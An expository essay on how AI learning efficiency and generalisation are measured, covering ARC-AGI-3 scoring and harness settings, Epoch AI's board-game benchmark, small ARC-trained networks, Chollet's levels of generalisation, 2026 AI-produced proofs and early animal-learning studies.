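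Without the squaring, the score would be 43%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks a system that takes twice as many moves as a person should get less than half the credit. Finishing only four of the five levels also caps the score at 10/15, or 67%, so a system can't make up for the missing level by finishing the others in very few moves.

The paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. It is 115% in the text, but the formula squares 1.15, which gives 132%. Both versions limit the score for a whole game to 100%, so the difference matters only when a fast level makes up for a slow one. A system that matched the baseline on the first three levels, took 25% more moves than the baseline on level four and half as many on level five would score 95% under the text's limit and 100% under the formula's.

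ARC Prize also stops a run when a model has used five times as many moves on a level as the median human. It calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished after that point would earn less than 4%. The effect on that level's score is small, but a model that gets stuck early also loses the chance to play later levels, which carry more weight.

A score of 100% is well above what an average person would get. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed to finish a level, and someone who took 1.5 times the baseline number of moves on every level would score 44%. OpenAI estimated from the logs of the human games that the average tester scored 48% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

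### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best of four frontier models scored 0.5%. Many of the early failures came from drawing conclusions too soon. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-5.5 mistook one game for the arcade game Breakout because the two looked slightly alike, and then wasted moves testing the wrong ideas. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 sometimes finished a level without working out how the game worked, so its success didn't carry over to later levels.

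Scores then rose very quickly. The table gives results under the minimal harness and under the one that preserves the model's hidden reasoning.

| 2026 | Model | Minimal harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
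| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The technology news site The Decoder gives the Opus 5 figure, and Faisal gives the December figures. If people do no better on the semi-private games than on the easier public ones, Astra's 62.7% was already higher than the average person's score.

ARC Prize found that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the position and plan moves. This is much closer to learning a game than the earlier models' guesses were. Astra also took fewer moves when it reasoned for longer, which made its runs with the minimal harness cheaper.

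| Reasoning effort | Minimal harness | Cost | Reasoning preserved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

When its reasoning was preserved, Astra scored about the same at every effort level shown here. When it wasn't, Astra scored 24 points higher at maximum effort than at medium, and cost little more than half as much.

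### Two settings and a threefold difference

OpenAI had already pointed out this problem in July. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished long commercial video games, so its score of 7.8% on small puzzle games seemed odd. OpenAI looked through the model's attempts and found two causes in the official harness.

The harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and deductions behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each view of the board has 4,096 cells, so only about forty views would fit, and on a long level Sol could no longer see the start of the level.

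OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and instead of deleting old messages it used compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. The weights were the same in both runs, so the lower score was due more to the test setup making the model forget than to any inability to learn.

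ARC Prize's original reason for a minimal harness was that a truly general system shouldn't need outside help with new tasks. It also had good evidence that scores achieved with outside help can mislead. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. It raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the intelligence behind a result like the 97.1% may come from the people who designed the harness.

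Zeng, Wang and colleagues described a harness called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan their moves. With Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema scored about 99% on the public games in July, when the official record on the semi-private games was still 7.8%. But the team used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, while each human tester had only one attempt. The public games were also available to anyone designing a harness.

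Preserved reasoning is a different kind of help because it contains no advice about games. A person playing ARC-AGI-3 also remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. Chollet accepted OpenAI's settings for this reason. According to The Decoder, he approved of general-purpose settings that developers didn't design for the test and every customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

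Comparing models fairly remains difficult because the choice of harness can reverse a ranking. In December, Fable 5.2 had the highest score under the minimal harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% with its reasoning preserved. Preserving reasoning raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by 48 points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 30. The minimal harness formally treats every model alike, but it most penalises models that learned in training to rely on their earlier reasoning. Scores with preserved reasoning are a better guide to how well a system learns in normal use.

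### Does a human-level score mean human-level learning?

ARC Prize had stated in advance that a system would beat ARC-AGI-3 if it matched or exceeded human action efficiency on games it was seeing for the first time, averaged across all the private games. Astra met this standard on the 55 semi-private games. Strictly, the standard also covers the 55 fully private games, which ARC Prize doesn't send to commercial models because they might leak. Setting the standard in advance makes Astra's result much harder to dismiss than one whose meaning people argued over only afterwards. Chollet had also accepted general-purpose settings before ARC Prize published the result, so he didn't relax the rules to fit Astra's score.

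One argument against equating the result with human learning is that the score counts only moves, meaning actions that change the game. It does not count reasoning, calculations or plans that the system tries out internally. The paper presents action efficiency as a single measure that covers data, time, computation and risk, but it measures only data and risk at all directly. A system could simulate a thousand moves, make the best one and have only that one counted. By Byrnes's way of counting, the simulated moves would be practice.

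The score doesn't count people's thinking either, but they had a soft limit of 20 minutes a game. Still, no amount of thinking can reveal what an unknown key does before someone presses it, so a system with a low move count must have learned a lot from each observation. The score is therefore good evidence that Astra learns from few observations, but it doesn't measure how much work Astra does to learn from them.

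Cost is easier to compare. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid each tester up to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game solved, or at most about $21 a game. Astra still cost at least 16 times as much per game as a human tester.

Cheaper systems soon came fairly close. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The system used a compressed open model and ran for nine hours on one graphics processor, which would cost less than $50 at ordinary rental prices. It tests guesses about a game with short bursts of moves, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in files it can consult after its context fills up. Its weights are not trained on the test games. But Frieder built the system specifically for ARC-AGI, and one of the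 submissions used weights trained on recordings of earlier play, so by ARC Prize's standards the result is weaker evidence of general intelligence than Astra's score.

Similar preparation could have helped the frontier models too. Anyone can generate thousands of games modelled on the 25 public ones. When Opus 5 quadrupled the record, The Decoder noted that Anthropic hadn't explained the jump, and suggested specially labelled data and training with rewards as plausible causes. Only OpenAI knows how many similar games Astra played in training. In Chollet's formula, such games would add to the system's prior and lower the credit it gets for solving a new one.

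ARC Prize designed the private games to differ from the public ones, so stored solutions can't account for the 99.9% score. Training could still have taught Astra a general routine for investigating small puzzle games: try each key, write down what changes, guess the goal, and plan a route. That would be a real ability to learn, and human testers who grew up with video games have something like it too. But it might not help with a task where a decision's effect shows up only hours later. A longer, messier game tests that better.

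### Ten plays of a board game

Epoch AI's benchmark EBR-bench tests models on *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. A model plays the opening five-day section ten times. Each play takes experienced people two to four hours. The model gets the rules, a map and a tool for looking up cards, and it can keep notes. There are 21 objectives, which it has to discover. Epoch AI counts only the better score from the last two plays.

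A good score on this test could come from skill that the model had before it started. Epoch AI therefore also runs the model with only two plays, both of which count. The gain from learning is

$$\text{gain} = B_{10} - B_{2}$$

where $B_{10}$ is the average of the better final score after eight practice plays, and $B_2$ is the average of the better score with no practice. A model that reaches 12 objectives without practice and 12 with it is a decent player that has learned nothing.

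That was roughly the situation in July. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports that models' scores stayed flat over thirty plays. Newer models did better than older ones only because they started higher.

A rule about fatigue caused part of the trouble. Damage in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so cards serve as health, time and resources. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds a day. A player choosing at random loses 3.5 cards a round and gets about five rounds. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds, because they pursued objectives without first dealing with the animals and obstacles that were causing the fatigue.

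The models also explored very little. Players choose a background, a specialty and a role before they start, which gives 32 basic types of deck, and the best type may be able to score twice as much as the worst. Although most of their plays were reserved for practice, the models kept returning to a few types, and in some cases they used the same one in every practice play. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives. A more detailed guide, with a recommended deck and explicit steps, later helped more. So the models had trouble both discovering good strategies and applying them.

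For a human baseline, Epoch AI recruited 15 people through the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. Two dropped out early. The others used a text interface similar to the models', and the best player achieved all 21 objectives. They varied in experience, and some had played the game before, so their results are a useful reference for what people can do but don't represent the general public.

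In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned the card because it lets players skip much of the planning that the test is supposed to measure. Epoch AI also checked that the ban made no significant difference to several other leading models.

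Banning the card makes sense if the aim is to measure broad learning of a complicated game. But it also excludes one of the more impressive discoveries a model has made in the game, since earlier models had used the card without realising how powerful it was. Changing a test after a system has beaten it makes the new scores harder to interpret, even for a good reason. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now reports that frontier models perform above the median person on average and occasionally match the best.

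Models have begun to improve with practice. In July their gains were close to zero or negative. By October, in one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten plays than with two, and other frontier models gained two or three. Epoch AI also found that the more capable models wrote better notes. The models' gains can't be compared exactly with people's, because a person can't play the game for the first time twice. Epoch AI instead compares each person's last two plays with their first two, which may exaggerate the human gain because participants knew that the early plays didn't count.

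The harness also affects scores here. Compacting the context at 250,000 tokens instead of near the model's limit raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Each change amounts to two and a half to three objectives, as much as most frontier models gain from eight practice plays.

Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, thought it was a very good game test but that the way it handled notes and summaries held models back. It found that models filled their notes with irrelevant stories and left contradictions in them, and it recommended making models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because keeping useful notes is part of the ability it wants to measure. That is a reasonable choice for predicting how an AI system would learn in a job where nobody helps it keep its notes in order. But a model that would learn well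 with more help could show a low gain because it takes bad notes.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, another practice test, covers more kinds of work. It has 134 tasks and lets agents work on each for at least 12 hours. Their average performance follows an S-shaped curve almost exactly when plotted against the logarithm of time, and learning speed appears to have doubled about every three months across model generations. The smooth average can hide tasks on which agents stop improving early. Scores may also rise because agents have time to try more solutions, rather than because they learn something that would help with the next task. EBR-bench avoids some of this ambiguity by making the model start again on every play.

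### Small models that start from nothing

These models were all pretrained on enormous amounts of data. A few researchers have instead trained small systems on almost nothing except ARC puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from random weights in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It trained on about a thousand puzzles, including the worked examples from the test puzzles but not the answers to those puzzles. The network learned a separate label for each puzzle, so it could apply what it learned from one puzzle to others without mixing up their rules. It solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

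Other small systems reached similar levels. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won ARC Prize's 2025 best-paper award for a network of seven million weights that repeatedly refines its answer. Vakde's network matched that network's score on ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC, which learns only from the puzzle it is solving, solved about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles and 34% of the training puzzles. In 2026, a network with 76 million weights, again trained from scratch, raised the score on ARC-AGI-2 to 35.69%, according to Faisal.

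*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that uses no neural network and instead searches for the shortest set of rules that explains a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the winning system of 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The program still relies on prior knowledge, but that knowledge is much easier to inspect than a language model's because people wrote its pattern-matchers by hand.

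These systems are closer than Astra to what Chollet had in mind, because most of their experience can be counted. A thousand puzzles is tiny next to trillions of tokens. But Vakde points out that the training puzzles contain every concept the test puzzles need, so the network only has to recombine concepts from its training. A score of 44% is also far below those of the best large systems. Nobody knows how many more puzzles a small network would need to reach 90%, or whether it could, so the claim that it learns more efficiently holds only at the lower skill level.

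The games show the same trade-off. A small network called StochasticGoose won ARC Prize's summer 2025 preview competition, which used early versions of ARC-AGI-3, with a score of 12.58%. It learned which actions changed the screen, then tried as many of them as it could. Because it had no prior knowledge of how games usually work, it had to use moves to find out what Astra could guess.

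## Generalisation: how far learning carries to new problems

GPT-6 Astra could guess how an unfamiliar game worked because what it had learned elsewhere carried over. How far a system's learning carries is separate from how quickly it learns and how many kinds of task it does well, although people often confuse the three. A system can be strong in any one of them without being strong in the others.

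CompressARC, one of the small systems that train only on ARC puzzles, needs very few examples to learn. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, it begins each puzzle with random weights and trains for about 20 minutes on that puzzle's examples, typically three. But its 76,000 weights then contain a solution to only that puzzle, and it starts the next one from scratch.

Lee and colleagues' language model learned ordinary text faster after training on moving grid patterns. This is far transfer, because text and grid patterns have almost nothing obvious in common. But the model needed a great deal of training on the patterns to get this benefit, and it was a research model without a wide range of skills.

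Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, report that OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, got 98% on SAT questions, 96% on graduate admission tests, 88% on medical calculations and 82% on the American law school admission test. But it solved only 5% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where the knowledge those tests require is little help.

### Chollet's levels

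GPT-4o did answer exam questions it had never seen, so it generalised to some extent. Chollet distinguishes four levels.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only situations with no uncertainty | A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every continuation |
| Local | New cases of a known task, after many examples | A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
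| Broad | A wide family of related tasks, including situations its makers didn't foresee | A robot that can make coffee in a kitchen it has never entered |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | A person |

In 2019 Chollet doubted that any AI system had reached broad generalisation, and he credited only people, and possibly other intelligent species, with extreme generalisation. He also matched the levels to psychologists' hierarchy of human abilities. Local generalisation corresponds to skill at one task, broad generalisation to an ability such as spatial reasoning, and extreme generalisation to the general factor *g*.

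A situation can be new to a system without being new to the people who built it. In the 1960s, Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogies of the kind found in IQ tests. A question might be new to the program, but Evans knew its type and had built in a method for it. Chollet argues that in such cases the developers are solving the test. He therefore separates "system-centric" generalisation, to situations the system hasn't met, from "developer-aware" generalisation, to situations that neither the system nor its developer has met. People manage both. They adapt to new situations within minutes, and they write software and fly aeroplanes, which evolution can't have specifically prepared them for.

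The private games in ARC-AGI-3 were new to Astra and to OpenAI, but the type of game wasn't. A model that has practised on enough similar games may need only local generalisation to solve them. *ARC Prize 2025* describes the same problem with the earlier grid puzzles and calls it "knowledge overfitting". The same puzzle can therefore require broad generalisation from one system and local generalisation from another, and we can't tell which without knowing what the system trained on.

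### Measuring the distance

One way to measure transfer is to test a system on a familiar task, change the task, and see how far the score falls:

$$\text{drop} = S_{\text{familiar}} - S_{\text{altered}}$$

A small drop after a large change is evidence of far transfer. The hard part is deciding how large the change is.

In 2025, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues rewrote 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a popular set of competition problems, in two ways. One version could be solved by the original method, and the other looked much the same but needed a different method. Suppose the original problem is to find $x^2 + 1/x^2$ when $x + 1/x = 3$. Squaring 3 and subtracting 2 gives 7. If we change the 3 to a 5, the same method gives 23. If we instead keep the 3 but ask for $x^2 - 1/x^2$, that method fails. We first have to find $x - 1/x$, and the answer is $3\sqrt{5}$ or $-3\sqrt{5}$.

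OpenAI's o1-mini lost 16.5 percentage points of accuracy on the problems that needed a different method, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 12.9. Models sometimes applied the familiar method without checking whether it still worked. These models are old, but the test design is still useful because it separates the effect of changing a problem's numbers from the effect of changing the reasoning it requires.

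The altered problems may also simply be harder, in which case even someone who had never seen the originals would do worse on them. Testing people on both versions helps to correct for this:

$$\text{excess drop} = (S_{\text{familiar}} - S_{\text{altered}})_{\text{AI}} - (S_{\text{familiar}} - S_{\text{altered}})_{\text{people}}$$

A model may score lower on new problems partly because they are harder than the originals. Scores from people who haven't practised the originals help to correct for this. If their scores fall from 80% to 65% while the model's falls from 90% to 70%, only 5 points of the model's 20-point drop suggest a failure of transfer. Jolicoeur-Martineau's small network scores 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, but people also take much longer over ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so much of the 37-point drop could be due to difficulty.

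People's skills don't always carry over well either, as Dubey and colleagues found when they disguised the objects in a video game. This counts against the claim in *ARC Prize 2025* that human reasoning isn't bound to knowledge in the way AI reasoning is. Human reasoning is probably bound to knowledge too, but less tightly.

### Rating what a task demands

Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare the difficulty of many different tasks by rating each question on the same 18 demands, from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven of the demands are general abilities, such as logical reasoning or modelling other minds, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long it takes. They also rate how hard the answer is to guess.

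GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using a written guide that describes each level with examples. On a sample that five people also rated, its agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 language models.

For each demand, they plot a model's success rate against the demand's level. They leave out questions that make a higher demand of another kind, so that a model doesn't appear to lack scientific knowledge because it got the algebra wrong. They then fit the same kind of S-shaped curve that Epoch AI and METR use, and define the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. With a slope of 1, a model with an ability of 4.3 would correctly answer 79% of level-3 questions and 33% of level-5 questions.

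Unlike an average score, a model's measured ability should stay the same when the mix of questions changes. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give an example in their preprint. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B averaged 62% on their questions measuring knowledge of natural science, and its ability was 4.3. Repeating the level-5 questions 500 times would have lowered the average to below 40% but left the ability at 4.3.

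The scales can also explain results that seem to conflict. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems. People have cited scores like these as proof that models can or can't reason. The model's level in quantitative reasoning was 4.5. A typical GSM8K question needs about level 2, while the hard olympiad problems need around 4 on several scales at once and sometimes 5. GPQA's graduate-level science questions need less reasoning than the easier olympiad problems, but the same model scored only 59.1% on them because they also need a lot of scientific knowledge.

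A good test of the scales is whether they predict success on tasks not used to train the predictor. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical program to predict from the ratings alone whether a model would answer a question correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.84 on familiar kinds of question, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar kinds of question but worse on new tasks and benchmarks.

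The method has weaknesses at the top of the scale, where today's best models are. The battery has few good questions at level 5 or above, and the curve-fitting adds an artificial point of zero success at level 20 that carries half the total weight. The estimated ability of a model that still answers most level-5 questions therefore depends heavily on this assumed point. The team's *ADELE technical blog* suggests that the same basic capabilities may apply to people, animals and machines, but the 2026 study tested only language models, using text alone.

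These ratings could also improve the measurement of transfer. Researchers could compare questions that make the same demands but differ in how unusual they are. Any drop in scores on the more unusual ones would then have little to do with difficulty. Unusual questions in the existing battery also tend to be demanding in other ways, so this comparison would require new questions.

### Reading generality from the curve

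If we put tasks of every kind on a single scale of difficulty, we can also learn something about a system's generality from how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get harder. A system with even abilities solves nearly every task up to some level and then fails, so its success rate drops sharply. The drop is more gradual when abilities are uneven, because the system fails easy tasks of some kinds and solves hard ones of others.

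The narrowness of this fall is the idea behind the measure of generality that Dhar and colleagues use, which follows a 2021 proposal by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. With $\psi(h)$ as the success rate at difficulty $h$ and $\bar{h}$ as the average difficulty of the tasks the system solves,

$$S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h - \bar{h})^2\, \psi(h)\, dh, \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{S}$$

This formula gives strange results. Take three systems, with the area under the curve as their overall ability.

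| System | Ability | Generality by this formula | Spread of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves everything up to level 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| B solves half the tasks at every level up to 6 | 3 | 0.33 | 3 |
| C solves everything up to level 6 | 6 | 0.24 | 0 |

The formula correctly rates A as more general than B, which has the same ability but might solve every verbal task and no spatial ones. But C can do everything B can and more, without any gaps, and it gets the lowest generality of all. The formula penalises C for solving tasks over a wide range of difficulty. A better measure is the spread of the difficulties at which success drops away:

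$$S_{\text{drop}}^2 = 2\int_0^\infty h\, \psi(h)\, dh - \left(\int_0^\infty \psi(h)\, dh\right)^2$$

This is zero for A and C, whose success stops at a single level, and 3 for B. It therefore still has to be reported with a measure of ability.

### Should generality replace intelligence?

Dhar and colleagues would measure generality, defined as average performance over a wide range of tasks, instead of intelligence. They have doubts about a hidden general capacity, and they point out that intelligence tests can be poor guides to usefulness. For example, models that do better on ARC-AGI don't always do better on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. An average over tasks also doesn't depend on a fixed list of tasks that prove a system is intelligent.

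In one example, three engineers each build a robot for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot for all three sports, and it does well. The second trains only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third tries to build in a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. But the successful robot also relies on a shared set of internal features for all three sports. If the sports' demands were incompatible, it should have failed too. The example assumes that general athletic ability doesn't exist, so it can't count as evidence against that ability.

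They also prove that training on $n$ tasks together can tighten the mathematical guarantee on a learner's future errors by a factor of about $\sqrt{n}$, or ten for a hundred tasks. The guarantee covers new tasks from the same source as the old ones, but not tasks of an unfamiliar kind. This is therefore local generalisation across whole tasks rather than single examples.

Generality is a good replacement for intelligence if we want to know how useful a system will be across tasks we can already list and sample. It doesn't measure how far learning carries to new problems, because a company can raise the average score by training the system on each kind of task separately. To measure that, testers would have to include tasks the developers hadn't foreseen, and they would then be measuring most of what Chollet wanted to measure.

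### Sutskever's claim

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview (Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*) that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His evidence included the gap between models' high scores on difficult tests and their performance in practical work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug might introduce a second one and then, when the user points that out, bring back the first.

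Sutskever's explanation compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because that student did well with much less practice. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because companies train them on every contest problem they can find and then generate more. He also suspects that researchers take ideas for training tasks from the tests they want their models to pass. A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but Sutskever says the teenager knows it "much more deeply".

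According to TeamDay's *Ilya Sutskever on Why Models Still Can't Generalize Like Humans*, a summary of the interview, Sutskever says that people learn faster than models even in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. This is his answer to the objection that evolution prepared people for the tasks they learn quickly.

### The mathematics of 2026

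In 2026 models proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, whereas if they were like the first student, they should do well in contests and badly at research. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which states that any network that stays connected when any single link is cut has a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. Faisal reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed.

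On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem dates from the late 1970s and concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. The formulas for larger tables have many more terms, but the minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut, so a 20-by-20 determinant takes only a few thousand steps. The best known method for the permanent takes about 20 million, and this number more than doubles with each row and column added. The proofs show that any method of computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that eventually outgrows every fixed power of the table's size.

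These results can be read as far transfer. The problems come from very different parts of mathematics, and specialists had worked on them for decades without finding a proof, so the solutions were new to the developers as well as to the models. By contrast, the author of a contest problem has already solved it, and a good student can finish it in an afternoon. Going from such problems to VP ≠ VNP is the step Sutskever expected to go badly, from contests to a career.

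The ARC Prize team interprets the same results differently. According to Faisal, it thinks 2026 showed that frontier AI could exhaustively work through open problems once somebody had formalised them. *ARC Prize 2025* had already named two conditions for AI to reliably automate a kind of task: the pretraining text has to cover the relevant knowledge, and something has to check the answers. Mathematics meets both unusually well. People had defined VP and VNP, recognised the question's importance, and spent more than forty years developing methods to attack it. A model could then try one approach after another and discard those that failed.

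The models can't have searched "exhaustively" in the literal sense, because a proof with 100 steps and ten plausible choices at each has 10¹⁰⁰ possible versions, far more than any computer could check. They must have been good at judging which steps were promising, and this judgement must have carried over to a problem nobody had solved. In Chollet's terms, that looks like at least broad generalisation within mathematics. The ARC Prize team's reading is still a good reason not to assume that this ability extends to fields where nobody has stated the problem precisely or can check the answer.

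To decide between the interpretations, we would need to know how many attempts the models made, how many other problems they failed to solve, and whether the proofs contain ideas with no close precedent. Companies announce their successes, so a list of solved conjectures is weak evidence of the failure rate.

Sutskever's claim is about both how far a model's skill extends and how much practice it took. The 2026 results are strong evidence against the first part, at least in mathematics, since very few people could have produced any of these proofs. The results don't show that models learn more from each hour of practice than people do, which is the difference between his two students.

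The models' abilities were also uneven for part of the year. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person on ARC-AGI-3, which fits Sutskever's description of a specialist whose skill doesn't carry over to other problems. But about five weeks later, GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on the private games. The unevenness therefore wasn't a lasting limit of this kind of model, though practice on similar games may have helped Astra.

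### Two tests of invention

In all these cases, people supplied the question. Demis Hassabis has proposed testing whether a system can come up with a new theory. He would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in 1915 (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, 2026).

The date is well chosen because much of the necessary theory and evidence already existed. Einstein had proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. The answer is also easy to check. A correct theory would account for Mercury's orbit and predict that the Sun bends starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, twice the value Einstein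 calculated in 1911.

The test would be hard to run fairly. General relativity would be new to the model but not to its developers, who could steer the model towards it through their choice of training data, rewards or hints. Even asking for a theory of gravity that fits special relativity would tell the model what problem to solve, and finding that problem was part of Einstein's work. Later knowledge could also leak into the training data through modern editions of old books or wrong dates in a library catalogue.

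A model limited to old text would also have far less to learn from. Ranke-4B, a family of historical language models from 2025 with cut-off dates as early as 1913, was trained on about 80 billion tokens, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained on more than 500 times as many. Failing Hassabis's test would be much less informative than passing it, because we couldn't tell whether the model lacked inventiveness or just training text, and almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed as well.

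ARC Prize plans to launch the ARC-AGI-4 test in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it targets an "invention gap", with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Case and Danger describe it as a test of open-ended innovation.

This may be hard to combine with the earlier ARC tests' principle of finding tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Chollet said in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when creating such tasks becomes impossible. Most people rarely have important new ideas, and almost never have them on request. The tasks will therefore have to require small inventions, such as an unforeseen use for an object in a game, or the human baseline will have to come from unusually inventive people.

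Tests of new ideas are also hard to score. If the test has an answer key, its designers have already had the idea, so it is new only to the system and its developers. The test can still be fair if the tasks stay secret and differ enough from anything the developers have practised on. If there is no answer key, someone has to judge whether an idea is both new and good. For open problems in mathematics, a computer can check a proof that nobody had thought of, but a person must first decide what is worth proving.

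## Animal learning: why speed does not rank species

The problem of comparing learners with different senses and prior knowledge is older than AI. In the 1890s, psychologists began to measure how fast animals learn, and many hoped to rank species by intelligence, with people at the top. They expected animals with larger brains to learn faster, but results on simple tasks never consistently showed this.

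### Puzzle boxes

The psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or stepped on a lever. A cat would claw and bite at everything until it happened to open the box. It escaped sooner on later trials, until its times stopped improving. Meister (2022), in *Learning, fast and slow*, estimates that a cat might try several hundred actions in five minutes, and that animals master such boxes after 5 to 20 escapes, depending on the lock.

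According to Intropsych's *laws of learning*, the species Thorndike tested differed in how fast they learned and how well they eventually performed, but their learning curves all had the same shape. Many later psychologists assumed that all animals learn in the same basic way. B. F. Skinner wrote in 1938 that, apart from complexity, he expected rats and people to differ only in verbal behaviour. If all animals did learn in the same way, speed would look like a fair way to rank species.

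The speeds don't form a sensible ranking, though. In one common task, an animal has to learn which of two pictures leads to food. *Serial visual reversal learning in captive black-handed spider monkeys, Ateles geoffroyi* lists the trials needed as 177 for spider monkeys, 400 for mice and 640 for rats. But its figures for chimpanzees, which have much larger brains than any of these, are 300 and 1,260. Differences between studies in pictures, rewards and training could easily produce variation this large.

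Giving several species the same task removes only some of these differences. In *Mice and rats achieve similar levels of performance*, rats took about 10 sessions to reach 80% correct on a task with sounds and mice about 18, but both did about equally well in the end. In *Divergent Solutions to Visual Problem Solving across Mammalian Species*, animals had to pick out a flickering light. Monkeys levelled off at about 85% correct and tree shrews at about 70%, while rats learned more slowly and did worse than either. Monkeys see much better than rats, so the task is partly a test of eyesight.

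Brain size may matter more among animals with similar senses and ways of life. *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees*, for example, reports a link between brain size and learning.

### Learning to learn

In 1949 Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, measured how much monkeys' learning improved over a long series of similar problems. Each problem had two new objects, one of which always had food under it. A monkey could only guess on the first trial, but the result showed which object was correct, so an ideal learner would choose correctly from the second trial onward.

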